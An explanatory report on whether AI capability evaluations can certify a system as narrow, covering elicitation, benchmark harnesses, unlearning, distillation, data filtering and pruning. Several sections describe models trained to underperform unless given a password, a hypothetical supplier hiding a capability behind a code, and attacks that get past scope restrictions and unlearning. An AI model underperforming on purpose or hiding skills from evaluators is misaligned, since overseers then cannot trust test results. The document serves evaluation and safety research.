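Nobody can hide a skill in the medical program from an inspector who can read its rules. A developer could add a rule that changed the program's recommendations during a test, but the inspector would see it. Mahran's conclusion applies only to evidence from behaviour, and evaluators often have other evidence. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model. Anyone who knows its architecture and training data can conclude that it cannot process audio.

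The shop assistant is the opposite case, because its standing instruction tells a capable model to behave like a less capable one. Language models can follow an instruction to do badly on a test, and Mahran cites experiments in which researchers trained them to approximate a weaker model's scores. Such underperformance hardly matters for certifying that the underlying model is narrow, since the model readily shows many skills when nobody tells it to decline. It would matter for a claim that the model lacked one particular skill.

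The statistics are most useful for the transcriber. Its training rewarded accurate transcripts and gave it no advantage for recognising a test or pretending to be weaker, so an evaluator can reasonably assume that it isn't concealing anything. That does not make it cooperative in Mahran's sense. Nobody trained Whisper to hide its ability to recognise coughs, yet its ordinary transcripts did not reveal it. Even when a system isn't concealing anything, a clean result can therefore reflect how little effort the testers made.

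The evaluator also has to consider that the people who trained the system may have hidden a capability. Mahran describes experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained language models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A supplier with a valuable exemption at stake could similarly train a transcriber to show broader capability only when it hears a code of eight random letters. There are about 209 billion such codes, so a tester who tried a million at random would have roughly a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding the right one. A million clean trials would put p below 0.0003% for randomly chosen codes, even though the supplier, who knows the code, could unlock the capability every time.

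## How hard must evaluators try before failure counts as inability?

A hidden password is an extreme case of a common problem. A test can also miss a skill because the tester worded the prompt badly, gave the system no tools or stopped too soon. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that more thorough testing can't fully solve this. Completing a task establishes a lower bound on a system's capability, but tests can't establish an upper bound because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a tester has found the most the system can do. More training, better tools or a new way of interacting with the system could let it complete a task it had failed.

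Evaluators face the same difficulty when they break a task into parts. Many language models can pick up a skill from material in the prompt, so a system that narrowly fails every part might manage the whole task once somebody gives it the right examples.

For learned models, the practical importance of this argument depends on how much difference extra effort makes.

### One model, very different scores

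In Barnett and Thiergart's main example, from 2024, Meta had published a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2 and concluded that language models did poorly on it. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the set-up was unrealistically hard, partly because it did not let the models write out their reasoning. They reran some of the tasks with their own harness, Naptime, which gave the models tools and let them correct their mistakes. On one group of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had averaged 0.05 out of 1 in Meta's paper, but with Naptime it scored 0.71 in one attempt and 1.00 when allowed ten.

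Barnett and Thiergart present the lower scores as percentages of tasks solved, which isn't quite right because the benchmark gives partial credit. But the improvement was large, and Glazunov and Brand's figures show that it did not come mainly from repetition:

| Model | 1 plain attempt | 20 plain attempts | 1 attempt with Naptime | 20 attempts with Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
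| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

A tester using the plain prompt on Gemini 1.5 Pro would have seen almost no improvement between the first attempt and the twentieth. She might reasonably have concluded that she had tried hard enough, although the same model could score 0.99. When a score stops rising, the tester may have reached the limit of her method rather than the limit of the model.

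The right method also differs between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime, perhaps because smaller models struggled to use several tools in sequence. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 when Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining what the task required.

More effort can inflate a score too. In another group of tasks, Glazunov and Brand found a flaw that gave the models an easy, unintended solution. After they fixed the flaw, GPT-4 Turbo's score with 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Testers who try harder therefore have to check successes more carefully.

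Those models are now old, but the scores of much stronger ones still depend on the harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports two scores for the same model on the same set of interactive games. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

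The two results used different settings for how much the model reasons, but that doesn't explain the gap. At the setting that produced the 99.9%, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness. With reasoning off, it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. Scores with the Standard harness did not rise steadily with more reasoning. Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning off and 17.5% on "low", so a tester who tried only those two settings might have concluded that more reasoning made it worse.

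OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to OpenAI, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

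ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it tests every company's models the same way. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. Using the same harness matters when comparing models, but it matters much less when claiming that a system lacks a skill, because someone trying to get that skill out of the system will use whichever harness works best.

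An evaluator can't assume that published failures came from a good set-up. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined academic papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine and law. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim without such details applies only to the configuration tested.

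### Recovering skills that researchers had locked

With most models, a tester who gets a higher score doesn't know whether it is the highest possible. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using models that show their full skill only when given a password. They measured each skill with the password, then tried to recover it without the password.

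Greenblatt and colleagues' most effective method was fine-tuning on demonstrations (examples of good answers). A single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. They suggest this is because a one-letter answer gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

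Demonstrations of only part of a skill could unlock the rest. For example, training on one category of mathematics problem unlocked the others. This sometimes worked even when each subject had its own password, though results varied between subjects in the multiple-choice exam. Demonstrations from a subject the researchers had not locked helped much less. An evaluator who suspects that a model has a particular skill should therefore train it on examples of that skill, even if she has only a few.

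Poor demonstrations were much less useful. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often remained well below their own performance with the password, however many answers they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, for which Anthropic used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

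A tester who can recognise a good answer but can't produce one can use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours the successful ones. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds, generating 640 solutions in each and training on the best 64. That is 32,000 attempts, compared with the single demonstration that was often enough before. The method recovered most of the programming skill but did worse on mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution for training to favour.

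Elicitation is therefore least reliable for skills that nobody can demonstrate, and Barnett and Thiergart expect the same problem with skills beyond human ability. This matters less for many narrow systems, because people can easily demonstrate skills such as translating or naming the emotion in a voice.

These experiments may make elicitation look easier than it usually is. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately trained the models to give strong answers, and those answers may have been easier to recover than a skill that a model happened to learn. When they locked small networks from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples. They also did not try to make the locks resist fine-tuning, as a dishonest supplier might. Models can also underperform on purpose, and a few demonstrations might not overcome that as easily as they overcame these locks.

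### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Greenblatt and colleagues knew the skills were present because they had put them there. When an evaluator fine-tunes an ordinary model and it then succeeds, the training may have revealed an existing skill or taught a new one. She can't tell which from the earlier failures, because a hidden skill and a missing one can produce the same score before training.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model had to absorb from the training examples. Before the model trains on each example, the tester records how surprising it finds the correct answer. If it gave that answer a probability of p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. An answer with a 50% chance costs 1 bit, and one that the model was certain of costs nothing. The excess description length is:

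EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

Here ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the surprises from the n training examples, and L is the trained model's average surprise on new examples. Subtracting nL removes the surprise that the trained model would still have.

Suppose two speech models learn to label a speaker as angry or calm from 100 recordings. Both start by guessing, with 1 bit of surprise per recording, and end at 0.1 bits, which means giving the right label a probability of about 93%. Model A reaches that level after four recordings, so its total surprise is 4 + 9.6 = 13.6 bits and its EDL is 3.6 bits. Model B reaches it only after 80 recordings, so its total is 80 + 2 = 82 bits and its EDL is 72 bits. They finish with equal performance, but A needed far less information from the training data, which suggests that it could already tell the emotions apart.

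Donoway and colleagues illustrate the difference with simple examples. If a model already has several possible rules for a task, one example may be enough to pick out the right one. But if the task depends on 100 separate facts that the model lacks, and each example contains one of them at random, the model will need about 519 examples on average to see them all.

Some experiments support this. *Bits That Count*, which measures the same quantity, finds that when a model already has a skill, a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large share of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 200 bytes, far too little to store the vocabulary of a new language.

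A low EDL does not prove that a skill was already present, because the task may be easy for any network to learn, as telling speech from silence is. EDL also depends on the training method. Early improvement may mean only that the model has learned the required format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer.

An evaluator can partly separate these explanations by taking a second model known to lack the skill, training it on the same examples, and comparing the two models. For the transcriber, the untrained twin from a transfer test can serve as this control.

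A good control is much harder to find for a general language model. An untrained model with the same architecture can't read the question, so it would need far more examples than the original whether or not the original had the skill. A better control would be a model trained on the same text except for everything related to the skill, but training it would be expensive, and someone would have to find all the related text. A smaller model that can follow instructions but fails at the task would be a cheaper substitute, though its size might also slow its learning.

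The evaluator can also choose training examples that cannot teach the whole skill. She might fine-tune the transcriber on 20 translated sentences about the weather and then test it on recipes. If it correctly translates "saucepan", it must have learned that word in earlier training. Similarly, in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, a locked model trained on Llama 7B's answers outperformed Llama 7B, so the extra ability can't have come from those answers.

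She also has to check that the model hasn't learned a shortcut. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes how a model may use an irrelevant feature that happens to predict the answers in its training examples. If every angry speaker recorded in the same echoing room, the transcriber might learn to recognise the echo instead of the anger. Testing it on recordings from other rooms would reveal the mistake.

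Whether training revealed a skill or taught it matters most for the input claim. A user might find an input that brings out a skill the model already had, but not one it learned only from that training. Similarly, Greenblatt and colleagues would say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, but not if the prompt supplies the capability itself, as a French-English dictionary would for translating words. The distinction matters less for the modification claim because the engineer ends up with a model that has the skill either way.

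### Forecasting an upper bound

One reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that an evaluator could estimate an upper bound even though nobody can prove one. She would forecast the range of results a system might achieve if somebody spent a stated amount on prompts, tools and further training. She could then refuse a certificate if, for example, the top of the 95% range was above the permitted level. She would base the forecast on how much past systems had improved after release, and check her earlier forecasts against what happened.

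Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, provide evidence that such forecasts can work. They collected benchmark scores for thousands of language models that developers had trained further in many different ways. For each amount of computation in the original training, they estimated the score that 98% of these models would not exceed. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

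q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the logarithm of the training computation in FLOP, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve and L is the most it can rise above that level. The numbers a and β determine where it rises and how steeply. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the curve gives 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a curve fitted to models from one period still held for models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the mathematics benchmark, the curve kept rising as training methods improved, so an older curve would have been too low.

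That is a better record than Barnett and Thiergart's argument might suggest, but each test extended only about three months ahead, and a certificate might have to last for years. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a new training method could raise the limit, and that their curve describes only the models people had built.

The 98% level is also a weak limit when someone is trying to exceed it. Even if the curve is right, about 20 of every 1,000 modified models will score above it, and a person who wants the skill can choose the best of them. A regulator estimating what most developers will achieve could use the curve as it is, but a treaty inspector would want a much higher percentile, which is harder to estimate because so few models score that high.

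The study also found that language models without further training were already close to the curve on tests that mainly require knowledge, but well below it on mathematics and following instructions. For such a model, failing at mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of inability than failing to recall facts.

### A named user with a named budget

Barnett and Thiergart accept that failure can support a narrower conclusion when the danger is misuse, because evaluators then only need to consider what the people misusing the system could get it to do. If the evaluators are better than the likely attackers at finding capabilities, their failure is useful evidence that the attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations are extremely likely to fall short of this standard. They expect that evaluators could outdo amateurs but might not match a government.

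An evaluator can gain an advantage over attackers by fine-tuning the model or testing a version without safety training, but the advantage lasts only while attackers lack the weights. A certificate that relies on this advantage therefore also relies on the developer keeping the weights secure.

The amount of testing depends on what the user can afford. Suppose that a user can make k attempts, and that the certificate allows at most a 5% chance that any of them succeeds. The highest acceptable success rate p for one attempt is given by:

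(1 − p)^k = 0.95

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the evaluator needs n clean attempts, where:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both equations and dividing gives:

n / k = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The evaluator therefore needs about 58 times as many attempts as the user. If each attempt costs $5, a user with $100 can make 20 attempts, and the evaluator needs 1,168, which cost $5,840. For a user with $1 million, she would need about $58 million.

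This assumes independent attempts and equally good methods. The evaluator needs only about 6 times as many attempts as the user if her method succeeds ten times as often as the user's, but about 584 times as many if the user's method succeeds ten times as often as hers. A tenfold difference is plausible, since Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt from 0.02 to 0.71. An evaluator may do better to spend money on improving her method before counting clean results.

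An evaluator could compare evaluators' and users' methods on a locked model like those Greenblatt and colleagues built. One team would use the evaluator's tools, another would have only a user's access and budget, and both would try to recover the same hidden skill. The comparison would be fair only if the second team was about as skilled as the users described in the certificate.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting how often a system succeeds for a given amount of money or number of attempts, alongside its best result. They note that an average score and a best result measure different things, and that one success is weak evidence of what a typical attempt would produce.

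Money alone is a poor measure of effort. In Kapoor and colleagues' trial with the iPhone app, 97.5% of the $1,000 went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review, and developing the app cost only $25. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 testing Astra with the Standard harness, where it scored 62.7%, and about $19,000 testing it with the other harness, where it scored 99.9%. A certificate that states a budget should therefore also specify the access, tools, training examples and working time the money is meant to buy.

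### The transcriber and the shop assistant

The transcriber is a favourable case for a limit based on a named user. Suppose that user is a customer with $100 to spend who can upload recordings and read the transcripts. The evaluator has the weights, so she can fine-tune the model, give it demonstrations of translation or emotion recognition and read its internal probabilities. If several hundred good demonstrations don't produce a skill, the customer is unlikely to elicit it with uploads alone. This inference assumes that Greenblatt and colleagues' results from locked text models also hold for speech models, which is uncertain.

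If the fine-tuned transcriber does show the skill, the result is less clear. The evaluator would need to compare it with the untrained twin to help judge whether the skill was there before fine-tuning, and to run more tests through the ordinary interface to see whether a customer could reach it.

Barnett and Thiergart could still object that somebody may discover a better method. An evaluator who certified Whisper when OpenAI released it in 2022, for example, could have missed the unlisted translation skill that Peng and colleagues found the next year. If the transcriber's user were a government with a copy of the weights, the evaluator would have no better access than the government and probably less money and time. She could report what she had tried, but her failure would be weak evidence that the government would also fail.

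She would also struggle to forecast an upper bound for the transcriber. Zhang and colleagues compared thousands of modified language models tested on the same benchmarks. The experiments on Whisper include no comparable collection of modified speech models, so she would have to extrapolate from a few systems with different training.

The lower bound is enough to refuse a certificate of narrowness for the shop assistant's underlying model, and further elicitation could only add to the model's known skills. An upper bound might still matter to a buyer who wanted to know whether the model lacked a particular skill, but it would be hard to establish by fine-tuning. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* points out that a large pretrained model is unlikely to lack every capability relevant to a new task.

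For the shop's website, the evaluator could try to limit what customers can do through the chat window. But she should budget for more attempts than one customer would have the patience to make. If 10,000 customers each try once and a single success is enough to cause harm, she would need about 584,000 test attempts without a success. If the model's provider also sells access to it elsewhere, a determined customer can practise there without the shop noticing, then use the finished prompt on the website.

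## Can a general model be cut down to one job, and can the result be checked?

The shop assistant is hard to restrict because it runs on a general model, and most specialised products have the same problem. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, note that developers usually make specialised models by fine-tuning a general one and rarely train one from scratch. A supplier who wants a certificate therefore has to restrict the general model or cut it down. The methods range from changing only its instructions to changing what it learns or removing parts of its network.

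### Instructions and refusals

Shops that relied on instructions alone to keep their bots on task have already had trouble. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) cites shopping bots that gave coding advice or answered other unrelated questions. It compares several ways to prevent this, using models with up to about 8 billion weights.

In one trial, Yunis and colleagues allowed the model Mistral-7B-Instruct to do six kinds of language task, such as summarising news and judging whether a film review was positive, and required it to decline everything else. The training examples of forbidden requests came from mathematics and programming. The test also included kinds of request absent from training, such as biology questions and recipes.

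| Method | Permitted requests declined | Forbidden requests declined, familiar kinds | Forbidden requests declined, unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on good answers and refusals | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

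All the methods kept the instruction in place. Preference training shows the model pairs of replies and rewards the better one. Circuit-breaker training preserves the model's internal activity on permitted requests and scrambles it on forbidden ones, so that the model gives no sensible answer to them. A probe is a small separate network that accepts or rejects each request based on the model's internal activity.

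The instruction alone let through more than half of the unfamiliar requests. Fine-tuning let through even more, probably because the model had learned to refuse mathematics and programming rather than everything outside its job. In other trials, fine-tuning did much better when the examples of forbidden requests were more varied. The probe did best, but it turned away almost one in five permitted requests. If each unfamiliar request independently had a 91% chance of refusal, a customer who tried ten would get at least one past the probe about 61% of the time.

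These models are now old, and newer ones may follow instructions better. Developers can also add stronger gates. *SCOPE* (2026) describes one that rejects or redirects out-of-scope requests before the model replies. Such a gate restricts the system, but the model is still as general as before.

All these methods can support the deployment claim, that the assistant does only its job for ordinary customers. The input claim is much harder to support, because a determined customer will look for wording that gets the assistant to do something else. Yunis and colleagues found that circuit breakers held up best against such attacks. Fine-tuning and preference training mainly changed how the model processed the end of a request, which left gaps for an attacker to exploit, while circuit breakers changed how it processed the whole request. Even so, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*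 (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that people have found easy ways past the classifiers that leading developers put around their models. None of these methods supports the modification claim, because anyone who controls the system can quickly delete the instruction or switch off the probe.

### Training a model to forget

Unlearning goes further by changing the weights to remove a particular skill or body of knowledge. It is difficult to tell whether the training removed the knowledge or only made it harder to reach.

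Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose that it had been founded in 1949 instead, and that a developer had trained a model in that world and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning really removes the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. In symbols:

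I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, and U(θ) is the weights afterwards. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, the weights contain no information about the answer.

Nobody can directly calculate whether unlearned facts remain in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They collected facts that a model could not guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and asked about the rest. The retraining could not have taught the model the remaining facts, so any it then got right must still have been in its weights.

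They measured the result with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods, mainly on Meta's Llama 3 8B, at strengths that reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. For facts the model had learned in its original training, every recovery rate was at least 88%. If the original model scored 80%, for example, the unlearned one would score at least 70% after retraining. The questions had four options, so a model that had lost all of these facts would still score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of about 31% in this example. In one trial, stronger unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material to 25%, but retraining still recovered most of the unlearned dates.

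Unlearning seemed to work much better on invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods left recovery rates below 35%, close to the 31% accuracy of a model that had never seen the birthdays. An evaluator who tested unlearning only on recently added facts could therefore badly misjudge its effect on older knowledge.

Researchers have since developed many new methods, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still uses Deeb and Roger's test to compare them. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that reduced recovery in every case tried, though not to zero. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that made a model forget one set of invented facts more completely than seven other methods did, but reports that retraining weakens its effect too.

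*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that, on three different models, the methods that looked best before retraining let the most forbidden knowledge return afterwards. An evaluator who chose the model with the lowest score on the forbidden topic might therefore choose the one that was easiest to restore. Recovery after retraining can also overstate how much forbidden knowledge a method left in place. One method had damaged a model so badly that its general accuracy was 26%. Retraining raised this to 55%, so part of the apparent return of forbidden knowledge was a recovery of general ability.

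Unlearning can at most support the input claim for one topic, and only weakly, because Deeb and Roger cite cases in which people extracted "unlearned" information with carefully written prompts. It does not support the modification claim unless the permitted retraining is very small. The test also requires a set of independent facts, and Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a skill such as coding is hard to divide up this way, so an evaluator could not use the test to check that the shop assistant's model had unlearned programming.

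### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* what would happen if unlearning produced perfect behaviour. They trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another with the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost the same.

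When Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model picked up the language much faster, even though an evaluator comparing the two models' answers beforehand would have concluded that it had lost its Korean. The same thing happened with a model that had learned all four arithmetic operations and then imitated one that knew only addition and subtraction. Mahran's proof had shown that two systems can behave identically while differing internally. These experiments produced such pairs, and retraining revealed the difference.

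Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model. The new network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. This suggested a practical method based on distillation, which means training one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). A developer first applies ordinary unlearning to a general model, then distils the result into a fresh network. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs but mostly doesn't acquire the capabilities that unlearning suppressed without removing.

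This made the models much harder to retrain, and in some cases they resisted almost as well as a model that had never seen the forbidden material. In arithmetic, the best teacher, which kept 80% accuracy on the permitted operations and 1.3% on the forbidden ones, produced a more resistant student than a worse teacher with 62% and 6.8%.

Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation:

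θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is a set of random weights, β controls their size, and α controls how much of the unlearned model they replace. With α = 0 the model is unchanged, and with α and β both at 1 it is completely random. More damage made the forbidden skill harder to relearn but took more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, marking it as permitted or forbidden, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

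Those results come from very small models. Lee and colleagues also tested Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, on questions related to biological and cyber weapons. The method again slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general knowledge exam fell by 4.88%, and rival methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original training.

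Distillation can support a limited modification claim, such as "this model needs about as much retraining to learn Korean as one never trained on Korean". Ideally, an evaluator would check this by comparing the distilled model with one trained without the forbidden material. Lee and colleagues had built such a model for their small experiments, but a supplier that could afford to train a large one this way would have little need for distillation.

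### Leaving material out of the training data

A developer can leave knowledge out of the training data instead of removing it from the model later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and filtered out text related to biological weapons. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main training set. In the milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training and restored those that seemed harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

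The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about relevant but relatively harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models on a version where they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

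O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much training as models protected by methods applied after training could resist. Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles also had no effect on the filtered models, though it quickly undid circuit breakers. A shop that used circuit breakers could therefore remove the restriction on its assistant by accident, for example by fine-tuning the assistant on a new product catalogue.

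This is better support for a modification claim than unlearning provides, but the limit is still modest. The 300 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training material would be the greater obstacle, because the test they used and its related datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. They also warn that another attack might work better than theirs. *DETER* (2026) notes that stronger fine-tuning has already substantially reduced the reported durability of models trained specifically to resist tampering.

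A more basic weakness of the filtered models was that they could still use facts they lacked if the prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the summary of a scientific paper, and the filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training together with the supplied text.

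The input claim therefore holds only if the user does not supply the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues observe that someone who can look up the information may gain little from the model anyway. This is reasonable if the danger is the facts themselves, but less so if the danger is what the model can do with them. For example, a shop-assistant model trained without any text about programming might still write a simple program if a customer pasted in a short manual.

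Rathi and Radford removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. A document about something else can contain a few words of forbidden material, and models can learn from them. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford wanted models that lacked medical knowledge but kept knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and their largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

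On medical text, the largest model trained with token filtering did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing computation by a factor of about 30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because developers would want to use them on much larger models. However, the token-filtered model still had some medical skill, though very little, so a certificate would need a threshold below which skill counts as absent.

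It is also uncertain how well these results apply to specialised models that do not work with ordinary text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes this as an open question for models of biological sequences, although their developers already rely on filtering. Evo 2's developers, for example, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from its training data, but nobody knows how capable the model would have been if trained on them.

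### Removing one topic is not enough

O'Brien and colleagues considered it a success that their filtered models kept their general abilities. Rathi and Radford wanted their models to keep every subject except medicine, and Lee and colleagues wanted theirs to keep English. Keeping such general abilities would disqualify a model from being certified as narrow, because a model that knows no medicine but can translate, summarise and write programs is still general.

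Unlearning, filtering and the distillation experiments all start from a description of what to remove. To narrow the shop assistant's model this way, the supplier would have to remove programming, poetry, law and everything else unrelated to the shop. Even the American catalogue with 19,500 task statements would not be a complete list of what to remove. These methods therefore give little support to a claim that a model has no abilities outside its job, though they can support a claim that it lacks ability in one dangerous subject, which may be all a regulator needs.

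Specifying what the model should keep would be simpler than listing every subject it should lose. A supplier could train a new model only on conversations about products, deliveries and returns. This works only if a model can learn the job well from such limited material.

### When a narrow skill needs broad training

Michaud and colleagues studied this problem with an artificial task based on parity. The parity of a group of bits, each 0 or 1, is odd if the group contains an odd number of 1s and even otherwise. Their networks received strings of 64 bits, in which four separate groups of four positions mattered, and had to learn which positions these were. Four extra bits acted as switches. If only one switch was on, the network had to give the parity of the corresponding group, and if all four were on, the parity of all 16 positions.

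The composite task is easy for a network that has already learned the simple tasks. Suppose the four groups contain one, two, three and one 1s. Their parities are odd, even, odd and odd. Three odd numbers and an even number add up to an odd number, so the answer is odd. The network can work this out from the four parities without processing all 16 positions at once.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, and most of the 27 needed no more than about 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

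Parity is hard to learn directly because finding only some of the positions doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 is still right only half the time, since the last bit can reverse the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four, so the simple tasks give the network smaller problems to solve first. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's first layer computes the parity of each group and its second layer combines them. Consistent with this, only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite task from the broad mixture, and they learned it more slowly.

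The researchers stress that the task is contrived and that real tasks may not depend on one another so strongly. They point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a large collection of text. But if a field such as medicine or customer service does resemble the parity task, a developer could have an honest reason to train a narrow model on much broader data. Inspectors under the draft treaty could not then assume that a developer who used broad data was trying to hide a general model. The trained model would still be general, though, and the developer would have to cut it down afterwards.

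### Pruning a network down to one skill

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network, such as individual neurons. Michaud and colleagues scored each neuron by removing it and measuring how much the network's error changed on the task they wanted to keep. They deleted the lowest-scoring neurons first, then trained the network a little more on that task to recover lost performance.

They tried this on networks that had learned two separate composite parity tasks. In many networks the two skills were entangled in the same neurons, so the researchers couldn't simply delete the neurons for one and keep the other. They deleted as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the wanted skill, but could often still recover some of the unwanted one with a little training. The result varied with the random starting weights, and in some networks the skills were separate enough for pruning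 to remove one and keep the other.

A change to the training before pruning gave better results. Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on the wanted task, with a penalty added to its error:

R = Σ_g √(Σ_i∈g θ_i²)

Each group g contains the weights of one neuron. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to the penalty. Halving both weights reduces this to 2.5, and subtracting the same amounts again reduces it to zero. The pressure on a neuron does not weaken as its weights shrink, so if the neuron contributes too little to the wanted task, its weights end up at or near zero. After this training, the researchers could prune the network more heavily and could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

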